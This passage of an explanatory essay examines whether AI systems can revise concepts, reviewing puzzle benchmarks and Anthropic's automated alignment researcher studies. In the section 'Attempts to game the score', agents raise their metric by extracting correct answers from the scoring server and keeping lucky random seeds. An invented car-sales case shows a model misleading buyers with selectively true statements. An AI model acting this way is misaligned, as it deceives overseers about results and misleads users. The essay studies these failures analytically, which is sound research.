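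Farmer proposes a larger test, DAB-30, with thirty scientific figures. Some have known links to other fields, which the test withholds. Others are decoys that look like figures from another field but have a different structure. The rest are open cases. He has reported no results. If systems without bodies reliably found the links and rejected the decoys, that would refute the claim that all abduction requires a body, but not a narrower claim about hypotheses on causes and mechanisms, which Farmer leaves out.

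### The cost of being wrong

Balani and Panda agree that language models cannot make the leap but think Zahavy has the wrong reason. Their example is Max Planck, who in 1900 was trying to explain the light that hot objects give off. Classical physics assigns the same average energy, *kT*, to every way the light can vibrate, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is a constant. There is no limit to how many high-frequency vibrations are possible, so the total energy comes out infinite. Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with light of frequency *ν* only in units of *hν*, where *h* is another constant. The average then becomes

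*hν* / (e^(*hν*/*kT*) − 1),

which is close to *kT* at low frequencies and almost zero at high ones, so the total is finite. No imagined sensation played a part in this.

According to Balani and Panda, Planck gave up a basic assumption because he could not tolerate an infinite error, though physicists can tolerate an error of 2%. They conclude that a system can produce a new axiom only if the penalty for keeping a mistake grows with the size of the mistake. A language model with fixed weights uses no more energy to write a false sentence than a true one.

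Historians of physics generally think that Planck was responding to new measurements at long wavelengths, which the best formula of the time did not fit. Physicists began to speak of an "ultraviolet catastrophe" only about a decade later. Planck therefore had an ordinary error to reduce, although the data did not indicate that he should divide energy into units. His case still counts against the claim that forming a new axiom requires a body, but it is poor evidence that only an intolerable error can prompt one.

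Their evidence about language models is also limited. They cite a study of entropy, which here measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words. On one set of tasks, the accuracy of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters fell from 100% to 17% as the problems became less familiar, while its entropy differed by only 0.011 nats (a unit of entropy). The model's uncertainty evidently did not reflect its mistakes. But the study covered only Llama models and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old, and uncertainty about the next word is not the same as a cost.

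An agent may already have to do more work when its code crashes or its prediction fails, because the result enters the next pass of the loop. The agent that ruled out an isopropyl ester and then submitted it anyway had no extra work to do, because nothing in its software stopped it. Balani and Panda suggest hardware that keeps adjusting a model's weights during use and spends more energy on larger errors. A program that rejects any report containing an unresolved contradiction would be a much cheaper way to test their idea than building that hardware. If the program worked, the limit would lie in how people use the models.

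### A puzzle that rules out the obvious answer

Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tried to turn this dispute into a measurement. They tested whether a model can abandon the answer it would normally give once the rules exclude it. Their smallest puzzle describes a machine with three stages and uses made-up words for its operations:

- The first and last stages have one state each. The number of states in the middle stage is unknown.
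- "Dax" leads from the first stage to the middle, and "rell" leads from the middle to the last.
- "Fen" rearranges the middle states. Doing fen after dax gives the same state as dax alone, doing fen before rell gives the same result as rell alone, and doing fen twice puts everything back.

The simplest answer is a single middle state, where fen has no effect. Shi and colleagues call this the canonical completion. They define it with Kan extensions, two standard constructions from category theory that fill in the missing part of a structure using only the given data.

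The puzzle then requires that fen change something and that the middle stage have at most three states. Dax leads to some state *p*, which fen must leave unchanged. Fen must therefore move another state, *q*, and because applying fen twice puts everything back, it must swap *q* with a third state, *r*. Only three of the 25 possible designs with up to four middle states are correct, so a random guess would succeed 12% of the time. The three differ only in how the states are labelled.

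Each model also received the puzzle without the two requirements, to check that the canonical answer was its default. A control version allowed only one middle state, which made the canonical answer correct. There were 259 puzzles, many with longer chains of stages. The table covers nine of the 14 models on the nine original puzzles. The four commercial models (the first four rows) attempted only those nine puzzles.

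| Model | Canonical answer without the requirements | Correct answer with them (%) | Control passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35 of 36 | 100 | 18 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36 of 36 | 98 | 18 of 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna Pro | 35 of 36 | 95 | 18 of 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23 of 36 | 71 | 15 of 18 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56 of 72 | 97 | 35 of 36 |
| Qwen3 32B | 55 of 72 | 97 | 36 of 36 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0 of 72 | 19 | 17 of 36 |
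| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 of 72 | 1 | 36 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2 of 72 | 0 | 36 of 36 |

Across all the puzzles, the requirements excluded the canonical answer in 13,300 attempts, and models gave it in only one of them. Those attempts include wrong and unfinished answers, so the correct answers are more informative. The three best commercial models reliably switched from their default to the right structure.

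Some of the failures had little to do with reasoning. Qwen3.6 27B often reached its token limit before it finished. When Shi and colleagues raised the limit for four models from 12,000 to 18,000 tokens, the number of correct answers rose from 177 to 353 out of 432.

These results refute the idea that language models cannot abandon a default, but Zahavy's argument does not depend on it. The correct answer follows from the stated requirements by the short proof above, and he already accepts that models can do deduction. An ordinary program can solve six of the nine original puzzles in about two seconds by trying every design.

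Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the test leaves out much of Einstein's leap. The puzzles give the model a list of requirements and the kind of mathematics in which to look for an answer, while Einstein had no such list and had to find the mathematics himself. The puzzles also have a known solution, and the prompt tells the model to look for it. Einstein had to decide that Newton's theory needed replacing when hardly anyone thought so, and before the observations that would vindicate him.

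### Better predictions in an old vocabulary

Even a system that could revise concepts might never do so if its task gave it no reason to. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, notes that with tools such as AlphaFold, people choose the design, the training objective and the framing of the problem. He contrasts them with general-purpose systems that can reformulate an open problem as they work on it. In May 2026, one such system at OpenAI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to the problem. The question, however, came from a person. Anthropic (2026) describes a similar case in theoretical physics, where people identified the problem and a model simplified and generalised the formula. Jeannot still considers it unproven that AI can produce a paradigm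 shift.

Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* warns that AI could lead to "hypernormal science", in which predictions within existing theories keep improving while the ability to ask new kinds of question weakens. Most machine-learning systems learn by reducing their errors on data whose inputs and labels people chose beforehand, so they rely on the concepts already in the data. In the nineteenth century, the physician William Farr found that cholera deaths in London were higher in low-lying districts and attributed this to bad air collecting there, but the cause was contaminated water from the Thames. An AI system trained on Farr's records could have predicted deaths more accurately without revising his assumption that bad air caused them.

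But the old records also helped to correct the theory. John Snow took the addresses of cholera deaths from Farr's own office and found out which company supplied each house with water, a variable the records lacked. A network trained on a fixed table cannot obtain a missing variable, but an AI scientist that can search the literature or request an experiment sometimes can. The argument therefore applies more strongly to prediction programs than to language-model agents.

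A harder problem for agents is that a better concept may not predict any better at first. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and assumed that objects moving through it shrink. His theory explained the known experiments about as well as Einstein's special relativity did. The advantage of Einstein's theory became clear later, when it led to results such as *E* = *mc*². Rewarding a system only for fitting the data available at the time would not have favored Einstein's theory over Lorentz's.

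Other features of AI scientists may have a similar effect. FERMAT's learned scores rewarded definitions that led to textbook results, most AI scientists have no stage for rethinking the question, and scientists preferred to adopt hypotheses like their own. But removing one of these obstacles has not been enough so far. Algorithmist has an agent that looks for better abstractions, but its results still seem to be at step 2. In LongChang, where nobody set a research question, 11 of the 12 models discovered nothing.

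The proposed remedies follow from the different diagnoses. Asimov Press wants AI that helps people devise new conceptual vocabularies. Zahavy's world models would let a system try out situations that no dataset contains. However, a simulator built from current physics, or trained on videos of everyday life, would tend to confirm the concepts that went into it. Farmer's design, the Abduction Loop, redraws a theory in several forms, searches other fields for diagrams with the same structure, proposes an identity and then tries to refute it. It rewards one part of the system for bold proposals and another for rejecting bad ones, so the system can consider ideas that look risky. Nobody has compared any of these designs with an ordinary AI scientist to see which produces more new concepts.

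### Whether newer models escape the limit

Evidence about what language models cannot do goes out of date quickly. Zahavy supports his case partly with studies from 2024 in which language models struggled with arithmetic. The two models that almost always failed the canonical-completion test, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, also date from 2024. Qwen3 8B, a much smaller model from 2025, solved 77% of the original puzzles. It writes out its reasoning before answering and the two older models do not, which probably matters more than the year. Anyone who had tested only the older models might have mistaken their failure for a limit of all language models. The same could have happened in LongChang, where only the recent GPT-6 Astra made any discoveries.

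However, all this progress is at step 2 or in tasks that resemble deduction. Neither older nor newer models have produced new concepts, so there is no upward trend to extrapolate. More capable models may not depart further from existing work either. GPT-5.4's research ideas stayed closer to their starting papers than those of much weaker models. The limit may still be overcome, but rising scores on other tasks are only indirect evidence that it will be.

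### What would separate the explanations

Much of the evidence fits all three explanations. The published discoveries and the large collections of AI ideas could have stayed at step 2 because the models lack the ability to go further, because they have it only weakly, or because they were given a narrow task.

In the dark-matter world, agents knew that the laws might be unusual, were asked to explain them and already had the concept of unseen matter, but still did not propose it. A lack of permission or reward is unlikely to be the reason, which suggests that the ability is weak or missing. In the gene experiments, by contrast, the same models followed reversed evidence far more often when codes replaced the genes' names, so they had an ability that the familiar names kept them from using. Zhong and colleagues also got a better result from an agent by adding instructions to be bold.

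No result so far shows that language models lack the ability to revise concepts, because a weak ability would explain the same failures. GPT-1900 is too weak a model to settle the question. The most reasonable reading for now is that the problem comes partly from how the models are used and partly from weak ability, while the case for a limit in principle rests mainly on argument.

A better experiment could start from the canonical-completion puzzles. Instead of telling the model that fen must change something, the researchers would give it readings from the machine that a single middle state could not produce. The model would have to notice this and add the hidden states itself. Shi and colleagues have already worked out how later observations can rule out an answer that fitted all the earlier ones. The researchers could then change one condition at a time:

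- Let the agent operate a simulated machine instead of only reading about it. If Zahavy is right, this should help most.
- Refuse any report that leaves a contradiction unresolved. Balani and Panda's account suggests that this should help, although they have in mind a physical cost.
- Reward explanations that also work on new machines, and let the agent choose what to measure. This should help if the problem is how people use the models.
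- Repeat every condition with older and newer models. If the models are merely too weak, the newer ones should do better throughout.

Hidden states are a familiar idea, so success would still count only as step 2. Testing for step 4 would require a model with an early cut-off date, like GPT-1900 but far more capable, and a concept that its training text does not contain. In both versions of the test, people should attempt the same tasks under the same conditions. If people usually fail too, the model's failures may show only that the tasks are hard.

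## What automated alignment researchers have done so far

An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes and tests alignment methods by itself. Anthropic published two large studies of AARs, in April and August 2026. In both, the agents had a lot of freedom to choose methods, but people had already chosen the problem and how to score it.

### Weak teachers and strong students

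People may eventually have to supervise AI systems far more capable than themselves. No one can test that directly yet, so a team at OpenAI replaced it with a question they could test. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a weak model can supervise a strong one:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers. This is the weak teacher, which still makes many mistakes.
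2. They trained a large model on the teacher's answers, mistakes included. This is the strong student.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

They then defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (achieved − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the answers right and the large model gets 80% when it learns from correct answers. A student that gets 75% has a PGR of (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0. A PGR of 0.97 would mean 79.4% accuracy in this example, so the student would still get about a fifth of the answers wrong.

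GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2, and nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues also rewarded it for confidence in its own answers. They pointed out that the analogy with human supervisors is imperfect. For example, future systems may be very good at imitating human errors, whereas a strong model today may not have learned to imitate a weak model's errors.

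Human researchers came up with PGR, a new measure for an existing concept, which is step 3 on the five-step scale. Other researchers have since used it in papers including *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025).

### Nine agents and one score

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on this problem in parallel. Human researchers gave each copy a deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. The agents ran their own experiments, shared findings on a forum and exchanged code. To test a method, an agent sent the student's answers to a server, which returned the PGR.

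The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies was better. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and a combined 800 hours of work. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent per hour.

The human result is fairly easy to beat. The two researchers tuned existing methods instead of inventing their own, and at eight hours a day they would have worked about 112 hours between them. The agents' 0.97 is also probably a bit too high, because the agents could submit answers as often as they liked and keep whatever happened to suit the test data. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in the full report on the study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that this made the test set more like a development set.

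Results on new tasks are therefore more informative. The researchers applied the agents' two best methods to mathematics and coding, adjusting settings but not the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still about double the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse.

The researchers tried one of the agents' methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues give its PGR as 0.78. If they are right, nobody has reported a trial of the method with a PGR of 0.97 at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out Sonnet 4's existing knowledge, but also note that the agents' methods tend to exploit features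 of the particular data and models they were developed on.

### Attempts to game the score

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem:

- In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and marked that answer as right.
- In coding, where the task was to judge whether a program worked, agents simply ran the program.
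- Some agents trained many copies of a model with different random starting values and kept the luckiest one.
- Some extracted correct answers from the scoring server. They changed one answer, submitted everything again and checked whether the PGR went up or down. On a question with two options, that reveals which is correct.

Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and after they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries, so they do not invalidate the main result.

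Running code is a better way to find out whether it works than asking a weak teacher. Doing so was cheating only because the task stood in for one where no such check exists. An agent that cared about supervising smarter systems would have had no use for the trick, but these agents were trying to raise the PGR. This is a bad sign for letting a score guide concept revision, since an agent can raise the score while losing sight of what people wanted the score to measure.

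### Borrowed names

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail. The best, with a PGR of 0.93, used an existing technique to find, without labels, a signal inside the strong model that separates true from false. It gave more weight to training examples on which this signal agreed with the teacher. It then made small random changes to the model and favoured those that made its verdicts confident and consistent whichever reply came first. The combination may well be new, but its parts are familiar, so it belongs at step 2.

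Wen and colleagues call some of the ideas "alien", giving a method named Overlap Density as an example. But Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) had already coined the term in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*. They used it for the share of training examples that contain both an easy pattern, which a weak model can learn, and a hard one, which only a strong model can learn. The weak teacher labels these examples correctly because of the easy pattern. The strong student can then learn the hard pattern from them and apply it where the easy one is missing.

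The agents' method instead scores each example on four signals, including whether the strong model's internal representation predicts the teacher's label and whether similar examples have the same label. It then trains the student on the top-scoring half. If these scores identified the examples Shin and colleagues meant, they would be a new measure of an existing concept, at step 3. But Wen and colleagues report only the resulting PGR of 0.75, not whether the selected examples contain both patterns. The agents may have given an old name to a different quantity, which is the reverse of relabelling.

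Another method, Epiplexity, has a better claim to step 3. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, introduced this term for the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. A long string of random passwords contains a lot of information in the usual sense but has almost no epiplexity, because there is no pattern to learn. One of their rough estimates adds up how far a model's error stays above its final level during training. The agents' method applies a simpler version to single examples:

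epiplexity of example *i* = (error when the model first sees *i*) − (error when it last sees *i*).

The method treats an example with a large drop as learnable and its label as more reliable. This is a new but modest use of the measure, since Swayamdipta and colleagues sorted training examples in 2020 by how a model's confidence in them changed during training. The method also reached a PGR of only 0.62, the lowest of the five. It seems to fit best between steps 2 and 3, like the segmented regression from Kosmos.

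### What people contributed

In this study, people chose weak-to-strong supervision as a stand-in for human oversight, defined PGR, picked the models, built the datasets and decided which tricks counted as cheating. Anthropic says it chose the problem because it was unusually well suited to automation. People also proposed research directions. Without them, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, and their PGR was only about triple the human baseline. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that proposing these directions was the only meaningful role people played, but that leaves out most of the framing.

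The researchers also found that a fixed workflow, from proposing an idea to planning and coding it, gave worse results than letting the agents decide what to do next. When free to choose, the agents ran small experiments first and moved to a full test only if those worked. Looser instructions helped them find better methods, but they could not change the problem they were given.

### Ten failures and their benchmarks

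The August study moved from one score to many. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in small open models. For each one, they supplied a definition and three to five tests from public benchmarks, and kept another test hidden. Four of the ten were:

| Failure | Behaviour to reduce | Source of the scored tests | Hidden test |
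|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Saying something it privately knows to be false when under pressure | MASK | DeceptionBench |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth | SycophancyEval, ELEPHANT | SYCON-Bench |
| Power seeking | Acquiring things covertly or doing harm for a needless advantage | MACHIAVELLI, InstrumentalEval | Other MACHIAVELLI games |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source does not support | RAGTruth, LLM-AggreFact | SummEdits |

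The others were jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards), prompt injection (instructions hidden in the data a model is processing), social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. The work on each failure went as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed the literature and wrote up existing methods.
2. Five AARs then worked in parallel. Each read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked.
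3. A monitoring model read the code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The AAR trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scored the result and added it to the leaderboard, and the AAR began again. This went on for up to 48 hours.

For each test, the score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method had covered:

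closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

This has the same form as PGR, with a perfect score as the ceiling. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares. Suppose a method closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three tests. The ordinary average is 50%, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 43%. If any test does not improve at all, the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't do well by improving one test and neglecting the others.

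According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The leading method also beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten failures. Most of the improvements held up in Petri, a tool in which one language model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the conversations. They also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Using a single test did not produce this generalisation, so measuring each failure in several ways seems to have been important.

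Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the blog version of the study, that the methods lowered scores for following instructions for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The summary understates this drop by describing the methods as working without degrading the models' abilities. The check on general abilities did not rule out these methods because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

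### Methods from the literature

The agents submitted 1,601 methods, one of the largest records of AI work on alignment. Most of the methods closely followed published work. For sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a published approach. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. The agents could switch methods when something else worked better, as they did for jailbreaks, but only from one known family of methods to another.

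Chen and colleagues also tried to make the AARs more original by running two more that could proceed only with methods a language model judged sufficiently novel. For power seeking, the winning method's novelty score rose from 42 to 66 out of 100, and the method did much better in Petri. For sycophancy, the score rose from 39 to 64, but the method did worse in Petri. These scores are weak evidence of originality, and even weaker evidence of new concepts, because language models judged novelty poorly in Bao and colleagues' study.

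The monitoring model flagged 39 of the methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these cases, an agent reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as best were flagged.

In a separate trial, the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, and its winning solution used only about 2,400 training examples. This suggests that a weaker system can help train a stronger one. But the agent could only write training data, so it had even less control over the framing than the others did.

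### Ideas from 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for the same tests. The participants had up to eight hours each and produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The best AAR method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

The agents' lead over the human researchers is less decisive than it sounds, because the agents tested roughly 150 methods per failure, while the humans never saw a result and could not revise their ideas. The scoring added to the humans' disadvantage, since failing to improve on one test reduced the whole score to zero, and only a trial would have revealed the problem. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the check on general abilities scored above zero. Taking the best of 150 noisy results also inflates the agents' scores.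 Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, and they note that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas.

Anthropic's summary reports that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap and people closed 20%, but the 20% is the average of six human proposals. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal at only 20%.

The best human idea and the best AAR idea for deception were very similar. Both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure, using its own honest answers as the target. Both also included cases in which the user's claim was true, so that the model would not learn to contradict everyone. The main refinement in the AAR's method, which it called "Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing", was to use pairs of examples that were identical except for whether a planted statement was true. The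 method belongs at step 2 because it is a variation on consistency training, which researchers had already published, although its name sounds like a new concept.

Chen and colleagues then did 30 runs in which agents started from one of the human ideas. The agents did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. Different starting directions had helped a lot in the April study, but those directions were vague and kept the agents from all doing the same thing, whereas the August ideas were specific methods.

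The August result shows that one more method from a person added little to what the agents could already find. Chen and colleagues point out that both groups had read the same survey of human research. The result therefore does not show that agents no longer need human ideas. Nobody tested whether the agents would benefit from a better definition of deception from a person.

### What "well-characterized" concedes

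The blog version's title says that automated researchers can "reliably mitigate alignment failures". The paper's title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The blog version also says that an objective benchmark, "not a fallible human", decides whether a fix works, while the paper refers to benchmarks chosen in advance. The paper's wording is more accurate, because people made fallible judgements when they wrote and selected the benchmarks.

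By the time a failure is well characterized, researchers have named it, defined it and found a way to measure it, so most of the conceptual work is done. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand for each benchmark before accepting it. They acknowledge that without benchmarks the agents have "nothing to hill-climb against", meaning no score to improve step by step.

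For example, all the scored tests for deception came from MASK, which counts a model as lying if it contradicts a belief that it states when not under pressure. A model that misled users by selecting true facts would not count as lying. An agent might have noticed this gap, but all it could do within the study was submit another training method. The hidden test used a different dataset, so it could reveal a method that worked only on MASK, but an agent could not score higher by pointing out that both datasets missed something.

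Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly for safety. They cite Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that errors can go undetected when research is hard to supervise. The choice is sensible, but it means the study provides very little evidence about work on the concepts themselves.

### An index of conceptual reasoning

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, and Anthropic have tried to measure skills closer to that work. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, define conceptual reasoning as reasoning about questions that have little evidence and no practical way to verify an answer, so that one has to rely on arguments. This is close to Carlsmith's use of "conceptual". The index combines three benchmarks:

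| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rate arguments against a position | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | Give probabilities and preferences that are logically consistent | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answer multiple-choice questions on decision theory | 20% | 100 |

**LMCA** contains 560 short texts that each defend a position in areas such as philosophy or AI risk, along with 1,461 arguments against them. A model rates the arguments, and its score depends on how closely its ratings match those of experts. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, reports the score as a correlation. The highest achievable score is about 85 because the experts do not always agree.

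**ACCoRD** compares answers that a model gives separately. For example, the probability that two things are both true cannot be higher than the probability that one of them is:

P(*A* and *B*) ≤ P(*A*).

The index uses 567 of these constraints, all of which the researchers checked by hand.

DTBench has 407 questions about choices in unusual situations, such as when someone can accurately predict what the model will do or when the model deals with a copy of itself. According to Epoch AI, random guessing gets 40% right. Claude Fable 5 got 98%.

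The weights give an overall ceiling of 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 ± 2.1. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA, the largest component, will start to saturate in about a year.

This is progress on skills that concept revision needs, because someone has to recognise a good objection before acting on it. But none of the benchmarks requires a model to introduce or redefine a concept. A chemist who believed in phlogiston could give perfectly consistent probabilities and get full marks on ACCoRD. In LMCA, a model that rejected the experts' framing for a good reason would lose points for disagreeing with them. Emery Cooper rated nearly all of the arguments, so the score also depends heavily on one researcher's judgement. Raters agreed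 with each other more than they agreed with models, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

DTBench includes 130 questions about a model's attitudes on an unresolved conceptual dispute, namely what makes a decision rational. The index leaves them out because they have no objectively correct answers. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but proposed definitions usually can't be checked against a correct answer either, so rising scores reveal little about how well models redefine concepts.

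Cooper and colleagues hope to add a test in which models write their own arguments. They have already found that another model can rate such arguments fairly accurately if it first sees how experts rated other arguments on the same position. This test would be closer to concept revision, since a common way to attack a definition is to describe a case it misclassifies. But the model would only have to find the fault, without proposing a better definition.

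### Adoption by other researchers

Neither AAR study reports a case of an AI system proposing an alignment concept or measure that researchers then adopted. The closest is the measure of epiplexity for single examples, but people had supplied the concept, and the published results do not show that anyone has used the agents' version since. Researchers may have adopted one elsewhere, for example in unpublished work at AI companies. Both studies are only months old, and they rewarded agents for better scores, not better concepts.

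Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from devising methods to designing evaluations. If so, people will keep doing the work at step 3 and above for longest. Chen and colleagues suggest automating some of that work. Given a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure, an AI system would build a realistic test that reliably triggers the failure. If people had already described the failure, a successful test would be at step 3. If the system first had to work out what the transcripts had in common, and its answer helped researchers predict where the failure would appear next, the system would have formed a new concept, at step 4.

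## Handing the refinement of alignment concepts to AI systems

In both of Anthropic's studies, the agents worked with definitions that people had fixed beforehand. This makes sense as long as the definitions capture what people care about, but a definition that works for one generation of AI systems may fail for the next. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, calls this model splintering. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview on the podcast AXRP, he explains that it happens when the concepts underlying a goal break down. He compares it to physicists giving up the ether. Their earlier results did not all become wrong, but they had to find a new framework and extend the results into it. Armstrong uses the term "concept extrapolation" for extending a concept across such a break.

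Training makes the problem worse because a model, unlike the electrons a physicist studies, adapts to the definition used to score it. It changes in whatever way raises its score, including ways the definition doesn't cover.

### A model that stops lying but still misleads

In an invented case, a company uses an AI model to sell second-hand cars, and its researchers define an answer as honest if the model says nothing it believes to be false. They test the model in 1,000 conversations where it has a motive to hide a fault. It says something false in 300 of them, so its honesty score is 70%. Agents then find a training method that cuts the false answers to 20, which raises the score to 98%.

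After this training, a buyer asks whether the engine has ever given trouble. The model has read in the garage's records that the engine overheated twice in March and will probably need replacing. It answers that the car passed its inspection in January and that the owner pays for a service every year. Both statements are true, and the buyer concludes that the engine is sound.

Suppose that every false answer misled a buyer, and that careful selections of true facts misled another 50 buyers before the training and 280 after it. The share of misled buyers then fell only from 35% to 30%. By the formula from Anthropic's August study, the agents closed

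(0.98 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 93%

of the gap in the honesty score, but only

(0.70 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 14%

of the gap in the share of buyers who were not misled. A real model might well improve on both measures together. But nobody would know from the honesty score alone.

The researchers, or their agents, could respond at different steps of the five-step scale:

- **Step 2, a new hypothesis.** An agent proposes that penalising false statements taught the model to select true ones. It trains one copy with the penalty and one without, then counts each kind of answer. Any laboratory with access to the model can repeat this. However, someone must first have noticed the misleading answers. An agent that saw only the honesty score would look for the cause of the 20 remaining false ones.
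- **Step 3, a new measure.** Most people already think it dishonest to mislead someone on purpose, so the fault may lie in the test. An agent asks buyers before and after each conversation how likely they think a fault is, and compares their answers with the garage's records. Psychologists can check whether different groups of buyers give similar readings, and whether the measure matches people's verdicts in clear cases.
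- **Step 5, a redefinition.** The new measure throws up hard cases, such as a buyer who misreads a plain answer or a customer who asked the model to play a crooked dealer. An agent proposes that honesty does not depend on whether the statements are true. Instead, an answer is dishonest if the model chose it in order to give the listener a false belief, without the listener's consent. Selective truths now count as dishonest and agreed fiction does not. Experimenters can check whether the new grouping predicts anything, for example whether models that mislead buyers also mislead their auditors. They cannot check whether this is the honesty that people want, which buyers, sellers, philosophers and regulators would have to argue out.

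Philosophers have long distinguished lying from misleading, so a real agent that proposed this definition today would be borrowing it. The example only shows what a change at each step would look like.

### Automating the checkable research first

Part of the work in this example is easy to check and part of it is not. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), built a plan around that difference. He sorts research by how people judge it. In some fields they only need to see whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, they can use experiments, predictions and proofs. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue. His case for the plan runs roughly as follows:

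1. Making AI systems safe once they far exceed human abilities may take a huge amount of work. If AI speeds up its own development, human researchers may be too few and too slow to do it.
2. A more reachable goal is an AI system that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts.
3. Some of those tasks are conceptual, such as clarifying concepts, identifying threats and planning overall strategy. People have a weak record of judging such work, as the lasting disagreements in philosophy and politics suggest.
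4. Much of the rest is experimental, and people judge experimental science fairly well. Experiments on AI models also run at the speed of computers. Developers should therefore automate this part first.
5. The automated researchers can then test and improve ways of judging research, and people can use the improved methods to get good conceptual work from AI systems.

Carlsmith gives several examples of the last stage. Developers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other specialties can use the model to reproduce them. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find readers who miss them, and test which kinds of AI assistance help those readers spot them. They could also build a simulated society, ask for forecasts about it, and run the simulation forward to check the forecasts.

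The plan relies on AI systems to make AI systems trustworthy, which may sound circular. Carlsmith replies that building an AI that can do physics need not require much physics, and that building one that can do conceptual research may likewise require little conceptual research. He is cautiously optimistic, but he accepts that major conceptual advances might be needed first.

Even a step-5 revision can come early in his plan if people can test its predictions, as they could with Einstein's theory of relativity. In the car example, the new measure and the part of the redefinition that makes predictions both belong in the first stage. Only the question of which kind of honesty people want has to wait. The plan therefore allows much concept revision early on, but only if the automated researchers can do it, and AI scientists have so far stayed almost entirely at step 2.

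### Knowing when a concept is missing

In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, one reader objected that ordinary science already depends on conceptual thinking. He had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical signals and found two figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10. A researcher who trusted only experiments would repeat both measurements, find that both held up, and conclude that biology is messy. The reader's explanation was that one group had instead measured how long the chemical takes to leave the gap between cells, which is shorter than the time the cells take to reabsorb it.

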